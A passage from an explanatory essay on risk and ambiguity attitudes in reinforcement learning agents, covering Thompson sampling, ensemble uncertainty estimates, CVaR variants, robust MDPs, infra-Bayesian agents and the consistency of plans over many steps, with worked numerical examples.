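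Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, qualify this by showing that the method does solve an optimisation problem in each round. With two actions, let x be the expected reward in the coming round. Thompson sampling chooses the x that minimises

(m − x)² + νx

Here m is the expected reward of an agent that already knew which action was better. ν measures the uncertainty about which action is better, as the covariance between the difference in the actions' values and the sign of that difference. For the four members, m is 6.5 and ν is 2.5, so the minimum is at x = 5.25, which is the expected return of the even lottery. The squared term encourages the agent to earn close to m, and the term νx discourages it from choosing greedily while it is uncertain.

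This is a compromise for one round and doesn't assign a value to a policy over a whole episode. Qu and colleagues call Thompson sampling a heuristic that doesn't try to solve the Bayes-adaptive problem. In their simulations, a policy that plans ahead to minimise a measure of lost reward had substantially smaller losses than Thompson sampling.

How long the agent follows its sample also matters. Osband and colleagues' Bootstrapped DQN picks one head at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. They compared it with agents that had the same network architecture but either picked a new head at every step or combined all the heads into one policy. The test environments were chains of states in which the agent had to keep moving in one direction to reach a large reward. As the chains grew longer, only Bootstrapped DQN continued to learn efficiently.

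### Ensembles of return distributions

An ensemble can represent the whole act if each member predicts a full distribution of returns. Each member corresponds to one sampled model, and its predicted distribution is the roulette lottery for that model. Several research groups have used such ensembles to measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately.

A common method, due to William Clements and colleagues, compares the members' quantiles. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) explains that the method measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the members' predictions at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the single distribution formed by averaging the members' quantiles. The two parts add up to the total variance, as in the law of total variance from the first section, but they divide it differently.

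Suppose one ensemble member predicts a certain return of 5 and another predicts an even chance of 0 or 10. Both expect 5, so by the law of total variance, all of the variance (12.5) is aleatoric. The quantile method instead counts 6.25 as aleatoric and 6.25 as epistemic, because the members disagree about both the lower and upper halves of the distribution. For a single toss of coin B, with an ensemble large enough to match the uniform belief, the quantile method would give an aleatoric part of 1/12 and an epistemic part of 1/6, whereas the first section gave 1/6 and 1/12.

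Both divisions are legitimate, because disagreement about the shape of a distribution is also a form of ignorance. But they aren't interchangeable in a decision rule, because an agent that subtracts a multiple of the epistemic variance would penalise coin B twice as heavily under the quantile method as under the other.

The agent also has to reduce the whole act to one number. Suppose two models are equally likely, and an action yields a reward of 10 with probability 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. CVaR at α = 60% gives three different values for this action, depending on where the agent applies it.

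| Where the agent applies CVaR | Value of the action |
|---|---|
| Within each model, followed by an average across models | 2.92 |
| To the mixture of the models' distributions | 1.67 |
| Within each model, then again across models | 0.97 |

For a given α, the average CVaR across models is never lower than the other two values, but the nested value can be higher than the mixture's. Suppose one model predicts a return of 0 with probability 0.1 and 100 otherwise, while a second, equally likely model predicts a certain return of 50. With α = 50%, the mixture's CVaR is 45, because the worst half of all the outcomes includes the zeros. The nested value is 50, because it uses only the model with the lower CVaR, which is the second one.

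In the last section, CVaR of the total return, the mixture version, was equivalent to facing an adversary who could multiply the probability of any history by up to 1/α. When the agent averages across models, the adversary can change only the probabilities within each model. When the agent applies CVaR twice, the adversary can multiply the probability of each model by up to 1/α, and the probability of each outcome within a model by up to 1/α again. This doesn't always make it stronger than the mixture adversary, which can make a model less likely and, in exchange, raise the probability of a bad outcome within it by a factor of more than 1/α.

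*SENTINEL* uses the nested version, which it calls composite risk, and argues partly that this captures the total risk better than the average across models does. In simulations with a mixture of 100 normal distributions, the average understated the risk of the mixture, and the nested version came closer to it. This is limited support for the nested version, because an agent can calculate the CVaR of the mixture directly by pooling its members' distributions. The nested version is a different criterion, which can penalise an action more or less heavily than the CVaR of the mixture does.

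The driving results are more persuasive. On a simulated highway with ten other vehicles, a single risk-neutral distributional network crashed about 840 times per run. A risk-neutral ensemble of four crashed 617 times, so the ensemble helped even without risk aversion. Applying CVaR within each member and then averaging didn't improve on this (646 crashes), but the nested version cut crashes to 341. It also had the highest average return, since the reward function penalises unsafe driving. The experiment didn't include an ensemble that applied CVaR to the mixture, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from aversion to epistemic risk and how much from greater risk aversion overall.

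*SENTINEL* also gives less weight to members whose predictions are far from the ensemble's. This makes sense if outliers are badly trained networks, but an outlier may also be the only member that represents a rare and dangerous model. In terms of the smooth criterion, the weighting changes μ, while the choice of risk measures changes the attitude.

### Different attitudes under similar labels

Other combined agents use similar networks but handle the two risks in a different way. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2023) describes an agent that keeps a belief over the parameters of the return distribution. The agent averages the possible distributions under that belief into a single one, then picks the action with the highest mean minus variance. After the averaging, the decision rule cannot treat the two stages separately. The paper reports better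 results than agents that use only one kind of uncertainty or a weighted sum of both, so an agent may benefit from representing its ignorance even without a separate attitude to it.

In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) weight the two kinds of uncertainty separately. One weight sets an optional penalty on aleatoric spread, and the other sets how widely the agent samples around its estimates in response to epistemic uncertainty. With the penalty on, the agent penalises actions with more random returns, but it still handles epistemic uncertainty through a form of Thompson sampling, which on average neither raises nor lowers its estimate of an unfamiliar action.

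In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of uncertainty in another way. Their driving agent's network has several heads, each of which predicts a return distribution. They try two measures of epistemic uncertainty, the average distance between the heads' distributions and the variance of the heads' CVaRs. They measure aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of the worst part of the averaged distribution. They also count uncertainty about whether a car is hidden behind an obstacle as aleatoric, because the agent can't learn from experience whether one is there this time.

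During training, the agent asks a rule-based expert for help when either measure is unusually high. With the CVaR-based epistemic measure, this raised its success rate at unfamiliar junctions from 67% to 74% in fairly dense traffic and from 55% to 61% in the densest traffic. Each setup had only three training runs, and the improvements were about as large as the variation between results.

When choosing its own actions, however, Abouelazm and colleagues' agent maximises the average of the heads' CVaRs. This penalises bad luck within each head's model but not disagreement between the heads. In the earlier test with actions E and C, this rule selected E, whose risk was entirely epistemic. So the agent asks for advice because of its ignorance, but if no advice is available, it chooses a risk that comes from ignorance over an otherwise identical risk that comes from chance.

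### Do the estimates behave as they should?

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) proposes four requirements for uncertainty estimates. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains in one environment, and it should be higher in environments very different from that one. The agent should also learn faster and cope better with changed conditions when it samples from epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty.

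They added four methods of estimating uncertainty to DQN. Dropout gets a range of predictions by switching off random parts of a network, and an ensemble gets one by training several networks. Deep kernel learning and PostNet both produce uncertainty estimates that grow as a state becomes less like the training data, but deep kernel learning doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They tested the methods on three simple control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft.

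| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | PostNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty falls during training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling learns faster | Yes | Yes | No comparison | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is higher in very different environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling copes better with changes | Yes | Yes | No comparison | Yes |

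The ensemble's failures are notable because the tests were not especially demanding. For the very different environments, Charpentier and colleagues replaced the agent's observations with random noise, and the ensemble still did not reliably flag the noise as unfamiliar.

The comparison between the two kinds of sampling is harder to interpret because the pole and arm tasks had little aleatoric uncertainty to estimate. Chance affects the starting position, but the physics is deterministic. An agent that samples from a poor estimate of this small uncertainty should be expected to do badly. The result supports sampling from disagreement between networks, but it is weak evidence about how well the methods measure aleatoric uncertainty.

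The agent learned well when it sampled members of the ensemble, even though their disagreement didn't fall with experience or reliably identify unfamiliar states. Sampling can work if some members rank an untried action first often enough for the agent to try it. A rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation depends much more on getting the size of the disagreement right, because any error in it directly changes the value the rule assigns to an action. An ensemble good enough for exploration may therefore be a poor basis for an ambiguity-averse agent.

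## What attitude does robust reinforcement learning build in?

A robust agent doesn't need to know how likely each model is. Its designer specifies a set Θ of models that the data haven't ruled out, and the agent values each policy by its expected return in the worst of them:

V(π) = min over θ in Θ of E[G | θ, π]

A decision problem with this objective is called a robust MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Much current work builds on two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. In a typical application, the designer estimates each transition probability from data and puts an interval around it. Θ then contains every model whose probabilities all lie inside their intervals.

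A robust agent scores a policy by its average return under each model, then uses the lowest of those averages. Within a single model, it is therefore indifferent between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calls such a decision maker "risk neutral but ambiguity averse".

This is a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin criterion, which they derived by weakening independence, one of the assumptions behind Anscombe and Aumann's formula. Independence means that if you prefer act f to act g, you still prefer f after mixing both with the same third act. The maxmin theorem requires this only when the third act gives the same lottery in every state (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011, *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*). It also requires uncertainty aversion, which means that a mixture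 of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. An agent that meets these and some more routine conditions behaves as if it had a set of beliefs and valued each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. The agent does not weight the beliefs in the set by plausibility.

The theorem allows sets of beliefs of any size. If the states are models, the standard robust agent has the largest possible set, every belief over Θ, because the worst belief in that set puts all its weight on the worst model. A less extreme agent might be sure that the probability of θ₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the ten-round lever problem, this agent would value "always pull left" at 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, while the standard robust agent values it at 2.

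### Who moves first?

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) describes the maxmin criterion as a game against a hostile opponent called Nature, which responds after the agent has chosen its act. In a robust MDP, the designer must also decide how much of the agent's behaviour Nature can respond to, usually through an assumption called rectangularity, which has two common forms.

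Under (s,a)-rectangularity, nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for every combination of a state and an action. The best worst-case value then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

where P(s,a) is the set of distributions over next states that nature can choose from. The minimum comes after the choice of action, so nature can respond to the action itself. Grand-Clément shows that the problem is equivalent to a game in which the agent picks an action, nature sees it, and nature then picks the probabilities.

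Under s-rectangularity, nature makes one choice for each state, and this choice covers all the actions there. The agent chooses the odds π(a | s) with which it will take each action, and the value satisfies

V(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over P in P(s) of Σ π(a | s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | a) V(s′) ]

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Nature knows the odds but has to commit before the agent draws its action.

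Suppose an agent pulls one of two arms once. The left arm gives a reward of 1 in θ₁ and nothing in θ₂, while the right arm gives 1 in θ₂ and nothing in θ₁. If the agent pulls left with probability x, its expected reward is x in θ₁ and 1 − x in θ₂. If nature must choose between θ₁ and θ₂ before the arm is drawn, the agent can guarantee the smaller of these expected rewards, which is largest at x = 1/2. If nature chooses after the draw, it can always pick the θ in which the drawn arm gives nothing.

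| Policy | Nature chooses before the draw | Nature chooses after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Pull left | 0 | 0 |
| Pull right | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 0 |

The zero for the coin toss also follows from the set of models. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, each arm's payoff can vary separately, so Θ has to include a model in which both payoffs are zero. A designer who knows that exactly one arm is good therefore leaves that knowledge out of Θ by assuming (s,a)-rectangularity.

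The example illustrates a general result. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) explains that randomising never improves the best worst-case return under (s,a)-rectangularity. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that randomising can improve it under s-rectangularity.

The best mix depends on the size of the payoffs. If the left arm paid 2 in θ₁ instead of 1, an agent that pulled left with probability x would expect 2x in θ₁ and 1 − x in θ₂. It would therefore pull left only a third of the time, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3. It pulls the higher-paying arm less often because that makes its expected payoff the same in both models. Grand-Clément also proves that if the probabilities at a state can vary in d independent directions, the agent never needs to mix more than d + 1 actions there. With two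 models d is 1, so mixing two arms is enough, however many there are.

One practical reason to prefer (s,a)-rectangularity is that the agent only has to calculate each action's worst-case value and pick the action with the highest. Another is that the resulting policy can be deterministic. Grand-Clément points out that a randomised policy may be hard to explain in healthcare, where it would mean choosing a patient's treatment by a random draw. According to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), finding the best policy without either form of rectangularity is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every such problem. Rectangularity also affects whether the agent sticks to its plans over time, which the next section covers.

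### Does tossing a coin protect the agent?

The two columns of the table differ on the coin toss, which violates Anscombe and Aumann's reversal of order. Choosing a form of rectangularity therefore means taking a position in the economists' dispute from the second section. An agent with s-rectangularity treats the toss as removing the uncertainty, as Raiffa did, while one with (s,a)-rectangularity evaluates heads and tails separately. In Saito's model, these are the extremes δ = 1 and δ = 0, respectively.

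The condition of uncertainty aversion doesn't settle the dispute because, as Gilboa and Marinacci note, mixing two acts in the modern Anscombe-Aumann framework means randomising after the state is known. An agent can value that kind of mixing and still see no benefit in tossing a coin beforehand. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) predicts that people will dislike tossing a coin first, because they end up with an ambiguous bet either way and have more ambiguous events to think about. Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang's 2020 model makes the effect of randomising depend on how the unknown probabilities come about.

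This last approach seems the most useful for reinforcement learning. A fixed environment doesn't react to the result of the agent's coin toss, so the toss guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2. That guarantee would not hold if the environment contained an opponent who could see the agent's move and respond. A designer who assumes (s,a)-rectangularity only to save computing time gets an agent that prepares for such an opponent whether or not there is one.

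Even when the race comes first, randomising helps only if different actions do well in different models. If both arms gave a reward only in θ₁, no mixture of them would guarantee more than 0.

### Caution about chance can look the same

An agent that knows the model exactly can also value an action by a worst case. Suppose an arm pays 10 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise, and the agent values it by its CVaR at α = 80%, the average over the worst 80% of outcomes. These include all the zeros and three fifths of the tens, so the arm is worth (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10)/0.8 = 3.75. A second agent is risk-neutral but knows only that the probability of winning is between 37.5% and 62.5%. Under the maxmin criterion, it uses the lowest probability, 37.5%, and also values the arm at 3.75.

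The agreement comes from another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR_α(X) = min { E_Q[X] : Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω }

Here P is the known distribution and Q is a distorted version of it. With α = 80%, no outcome can become more than 1.25 times as likely, so the probability of losing can rise from 50% to at most 62.5%. Many other risk measures have this form. Grand-Clément gives the general theorem for "coherent" risk measures, which satisfy four conditions:

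- A payoff that is never lower has at least as high a value.
- Adding a certain amount to the payoff adds the same amount to the value.
- Doubling the payoff doubles the value, and likewise for any other multiple.
- The value of a weighted average of two payoffs is at least the weighted average of their values.

With finitely many outcomes, every such measure equals the lowest expectation over some set of distributions. The minimum in a robust agent's formula could therefore reflect either ignorance of the odds or aversion to risk when the odds are known.

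The equivalence between risk aversion and robustness also holds over many steps, but its form depends on where the agent applies the risk measure. Takayuki Osogami showed in 2012 that an agent that applies a coherent risk measure afresh at every step is equivalent to a robust agent with a rectangular set of models. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved a counterpart for the CVaR of the total. In their result, nature can change only transition probabilities, and the changes along any one history can multiply to at most 1/α, the same limit that Rigter and colleagues' adversary has in the section on Bayes-adaptive agents. With α = 1%, the limit is a factor of 100, so nature could double the probability of a bad transition six times along one history but not seven.

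A game of ten fair coin tosses that pays 1 for each head shows how much this budget matters. An agent that applies an 80% CVaR at each toss values the game at 3.75, because nature can lower the chance of heads to 37.5% every time. An agent that applies it to the total payoff values the game at 4.45. Chow and colleagues describe the step-by-step version as very conservative, since it allows the worst to happen at every step.

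One way to tell an agent that dislikes known odds from one that doesn't know them is to give both more data. If the arm pays half the time, the second agent's interval narrows around 50% and its value for the arm rises towards 5. The CVaR agent already knew the odds, so its value stays at 3.75. Some designers use CVaR for robustness. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, builds its method on the formula above to protect against modelling errors. If α stays fixed, an agent of this kind remains cautious even when its model is exactly right.

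### Putting the weights back

Several softer criteria bring back the belief μ. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* treats them as one family. The agent calculates a policy's expected return in each model, which gives a random quantity whose distribution comes from μ, and then applies a risk measure ρ to it:

V(π) = ρ( E[G | θ, π] ), with θ drawn from μ

The agent is ambiguity-neutral if ρ is the mean and robust if ρ is the minimum. The percentile criterion lies between them and uses a quantile, such as the return that the policy reaches in models with a total probability of at least 90%. Soft-robust criteria use other risk measures, such as the CVaR across models.

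Suppose a risky policy has an expected return of 10 in θ₁ and −20 in θ₂. The table shows its value as θ₂ becomes less likely.

| Criterion | θ₂ has probability 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 8.5 | 9.97 |
| 10th percentile | −20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% CVaR across models | −20 | −5 | 9.7 |
| Worst model | −20 | −20 | −20 |

If a safe policy returned 5 in both models, the robust agent would always choose it. The CVaR agent would switch to the risky policy once θ₂ was unlikely enough. The percentile agent would switch sooner, and at 5% it would ignore θ₂, even if the risky policy returned −20,000 there.

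The percentile criterion can even make an agent ambiguity-seeking. For example, if there is no randomness within θ₁ or θ₂, the risky policy in the middle column has the same predictive distribution as a policy that returns 10 with probability 95% and −20 with probability 5% in every model. The percentile agent values the second policy at 8.5, its expected return in every model, but values the risky policy at 10, so it prefers the epistemic risk. An agent that uses the CVaR across models never has this preference, because the CVaR is never above the mean.

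Another way to soften the worst case is to let nature choose any belief but charge it for straying from μ. Bariletto and colleagues describe a general version, called variational preferences, in which the charge can be any suitable function of the distribution that nature picks. One choice of charge gives back an agent from the third section. For the smooth criterion with a linear u and φ(x) = −e^(−κx), the value in money is

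V(π) = min over q of [ Σ q(θ) E[G | θ, π] + (1/κ) · KL(q ‖ μ) ]

where q is nature's belief and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from μ. For "always pull left" with κ = 0.1, nature lowers the probability of θ₁ from 0.5 to 0.35. This reduces the expected return to 4.13 and costs nature 0.43, which gives the value of 4.56 reported earlier. As κ grows the charge shrinks, and nature moves all the weight to the worst model.

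The choice of Θ can also bring weights back in. If Θ contains the true model with probability 95%, the worst-case return is a lower bound on the true return with at least that probability. The robust agent is then a cautious approximation to a percentile agent, but the approximation can be very loose. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, give a standard formula, which uses no prior belief, for the size of Θ. With ten states, two actions and 100 observations of each action in each state, the formula allows every transition distribution to differ from its estimate by a total of 0.51, out of a maximum of 2.

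Russel and Petrik instead use a Bayesian belief to find the smallest set that is likely enough to contain the true model. They then drop this requirement, as long as the lower bound on the return still holds. In an invasive-species control problem, the sets that used no prior gave very conservative estimates. The Bayesian sets did somewhat better, and dropping the requirement nearly halved the remaining error. None of the robust methods overestimated the return, although the design allowed them to do so 5% of the time. Russel and Petrik attribute the excess conservatism partly to rectangularity.

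### Infra-Bayesian agents

All these agents assume that the true environment is in their set of models. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is for agents that can't assume this, perhaps because the world is too complex to model. The theory distinguishes uncertainty to which the agent can assign probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where the agent has no basis for assigning them.

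Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent averages over hypotheses that have weights, takes the worst case over those that don't, and can nest one operation inside the other. It can therefore represent Gilboa and Schmeidler's intermediate sets, in which some probabilities are fixed and others are open.

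Each element of the infra-Bayesian agent's belief state consists of a probability distribution m over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. For a return function f, each element gives the value λE_m[f] + b, and the agent uses the lowest of these values. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds the return it had expected from them to b and then rescales everything, whereas a Bayesian agent discards them. This update helps to keep the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. With only one element, the agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian one, and it did in four two-armed test problems.

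The next test had two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change at every step in an unknown way. The infra-Bayesian agent knew only that the chance was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. It always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average payoff of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had kept paying more, because past payoffs are no guide when the chances might be set to work against it. Its worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best policy) was lower than that of the Bayesian agents in the comparison. But those agents were certain of one extreme combination of chances, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform belief would also have chosen the second arm.

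They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains 1, and an opaque box contains 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. The predictor responds to the agent's choice probabilities, not to the choice it draws from them, much like nature under s-rectangularity. However, the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test doesn't measure its attitude to ambiguity.

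The most informative test was a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was which, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

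| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. The prior had to be very wrong for the Bayesian agent to do so poorly. The reported regrets fit a 1% chance of disaster per pull and runs of 100 rounds. With those numbers, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid that arm once it put the probability of a risky world above 4%. An agent that started with even odds of a risky world would therefore have been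 cautious too.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls out of 100. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign the risky world a probability that evidence of safety could lower, so it kept avoiding the better arm.

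## Can separate attitudes survive planning over many steps?

An agent that acts over many steps can reconsider its plan along the way. If it maximises expected utility and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, reconsidering gives it no reason to change the plan. An agent that treats epistemic risk differently from aleatoric risk may plan what to do if it learns something, then want to drop that plan once it learns it. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, describe it as an important concern in the economics literature about agents whose beliefs are sets of probabilities.

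### Abandoning a plan

Ellsberg's three-colour urn, from the third section, holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Suppose someone draws a ball and announces whether it is black. If it is, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent must bet on red or green, and wins 1 if it guesses correctly.

If the agent plans before the draw to bet on green, it wins if the ball is green or black, which has a known chance of 2/3. If it plans to bet on red, it wins if the ball is red or black, which could have a chance of only 1/3. A maxmin agent therefore plans to bet on green.

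Now the agent hears that the ball is not black and updates every probability distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. If the urn holds g green balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + g), between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of green is g/(30 + g), between 0 and 2/3. The worst case is 1/3 for red and 0 for green, so the agent switches to red. It has now followed the plan it rejected, which guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning over the whole game instead of 2/3. If it foresaw the switch, it would give up as much as a third of the prize to place its bet before the announcement.

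An agent with a single belief can't reverse in this way. After the announcement, it divides its probabilities for red and green by the same number, so the larger one stays larger.

The smooth criterion has the same problem. Suppose the 60 unknown balls are either all black or all green, with even odds, and φ(x) = √x. Before the draw, the agent values the green plan at 0.667 and the red plan at 0.622. An announcement of "not black" is three times as likely if the 60 balls are green, so it raises the probability that they are all green to 3/4. The agent then values a bet on red at 0.467 and a bet on green at 0.375, so it switches to red.

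The agent switches because its preference between red and green depends on the prize for black, as in Ellsberg's original choices. Once the agent learns that the ball is not black, updating by Bayes' rule removes that prize from the calculation.

An agent could keep counting the prize for black after black has been ruled out. The infra-Bayesian update from the previous section does this by adding the return that the agent had expected from the excluded outcomes. In the urn, this return is the probability of black under each distribution. Before rescaling, the worst-case score is still 2/3 for green and 1/3 for red, so the agent sticks to its plan. It still values the original two-stage bet, but its choice now depends on a prize it can no longer win.

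### Enlarging the set of models

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a different remedy, which keeps Bayes' rule and changes the set of distributions. They called a set rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the next observation with any other members' probabilities for what follows each observation always gives a distribution in the set.

With a rectangular set, the agent can find the worst case for the whole game by working backwards, taking the worst case at each step. The plan that is best at the start then stays best later. In robust MDPs, (s,a)-rectangularity and s-rectangularity apply this idea to transition probabilities.

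The urn shows the drawback of a rectangular set. In the original set, the chance of black runs from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red if the ball is not black runs from 1/3 to 1. These two numbers rise together, because more black balls means fewer green ones. A rectangular set has to include every combination of them, even those that contradict the agent's knowledge that 30 of the 90 balls are red. One combination has no chance of black and a certainty of red if the ball is not black, which would mean that all 90 balls are red. Another gives red a chance of only 1/9, which would mean that only 10 are.

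With the enlarged set, the worst case is 0 for the green plan and 1/3 for the red plan, so the agent bets on red both before and after the announcement. Its choices are consistent, but it now assigns a value of 0 to a plan with a known 2/3 chance of winning.

The enlargement can do more harm in longer problems. Suppose a coin has a fixed bias somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent alternates between betting on heads and tails for 100 tosses. It expects to win 50 times whatever the bias is. The smallest rectangular set that includes all these biases also lets the bias change at every toss, so heads can have a chance of 0.3 whenever the agent bets on heads and 0.7 whenever it bets on tails. The worst case falls to 30 expected wins, and alternating no longer works as a hedge. The agent also can't learn from the tosses, because earlier results don't narrow the range of possible biases at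 the next one.

The larger set accurately describes what the agent knows if the coin can change between tosses. If the coin is fixed, however, the designer has made planning consistent by adding models that nobody believed. Galeazzi and Rich note that later researchers have identified conditions under which inconsistency cannot arise, and that some of them question whether the usual examples show any inconsistency.

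### Which attitudes work with state-by-state planning?

Rectangularity helps agents that plan for the worst case. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, by Axel Benyamine and colleagues, examines which other attitudes to epistemic risk allow an agent to plan one state at a time. It uses the objective from the previous section, which applies a risk measure ρ to a policy's expected returns across models.

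Dynamic programming calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. One such calculation is called a Bellman backup. For a fixed policy, it replaces a list of state values v by

(Tv)(s) = ρ( E[r + γv(s′) | s, θ, π] )

If V(s) is the value of the original objective when the agent starts in state s, a backup should leave V unchanged. Otherwise, a planner that repeats the backup until the values converge will find the value of a different objective.

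The answer depends on how long a model lasts. The environment can draw θ once and keep it, which gives a static model, or draw a new θ from μ at every step, which gives resampled models. A robot with an unknown motor defect faces a static model, because the defect is the same at each step.

Benyamine and colleagues give an example with two states, Start and End. Each step in Start pays 1 and End pays nothing. From Start, the agent stays with an unknown probability X and otherwise moves to End for good. There is only one action, the discount factor is 1/2, and the belief about X is uniform from 0 to 1. If X is static, the expected return for a given X is

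1 + X/2 + X²/4 + … = 1/(1 − X/2)

The average of this over all values of X is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. One backup of that number, with the mean as ρ, gives

1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 ≈ 1.347

where the first ½ is the discount factor and the second is the average of X. Further backups bring the number down to 4/3, which is the correct value if the environment draws a new X at every step.

The backup is too low because it ignores what the agent learns by staying. An agent that is still in Start after one step has evidence that X is high. Its updated belief makes Start worth 1.545, and a backup that uses this number for the next step gives exactly 1.386. The same example works for other risk measures:

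| Risk measure across models | Original bet, X static | After one backup | After many backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.386 | 1.347 | 1.333 |
| 50% CVaR | 1.151 | 1.144 | 1.143 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best case | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The main theorem covers every risk measure that is monotone and law-invariant. A measure is monotone if raising the return in some models without lowering it in others never reduces the value. It is law-invariant if the value depends only on the probability distribution of the expected returns. The mean, percentiles, CVaR and the exponential version of the smooth criterion all meet both conditions. For static models, only the worst case and the best case satisfy the Bellman equations in every environment the theorem considers. For resampled models, only the worst case, the best case and the mean do.

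The class leaves out environments in which uncertainty about one state is linked to uncertainty about another, or in which the set of possible models has gaps. This makes the theorem stronger, because even robust agents can fail in those environments. A companion theorem replaces monotonicity with a form of continuity, which requires that a small change in the distribution of returns has only a small effect on the value. No measure then qualifies for static models. The worst case fails the continuity requirement because a very unlikely model can determine the whole value.

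An agent can have a moderate, adjustable aversion to aleatoric risk and still plan consistently. Benyamine and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer for agents that know the model and apply a risk measure to the return itself. Among law-invariant risk measures that meet a technical condition, only the entropic risk measure is consistent over time. It corresponds to exponential utility and includes the mean as a special case. For epistemic risk about a static model, however, state-by-state planning allows only the extreme attitudes.

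### How the proof works

The proof of the main theorem uses a small environment with one action. From the start, the agent goes left with probability Z and right with probability 1 − Z. Its expected return after that is X on the left and Y on the right. All three numbers depend on the model, and they are independent of one another. If backups are correct, replacing X and Y by their values must leave the value at the start unchanged:

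ρ( γ[ZX + (1 − Z)Y] ) = ρ( γ[Zρ(X) + (1 − Z)ρ(Y)] )

Simple choices of Z then lead to two rules. Multiplying every return by a positive number must multiply the value by that number, and the value of a sum of independent quantities must be the sum of their values.

The exponential criterion breaks the scaling rule. With κ = 0.1, the value of "always pull left" was 4.56 when the expected returns were 8 and 2. Doubling the returns to 16 and 4 raises the value to 8.30, which is less than double. CVaR breaks the addition rule, because the 50% CVaR of a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 is 0.25, but the 50% CVaR of the sum of two independent draws is 0.67 rather than 0.5.

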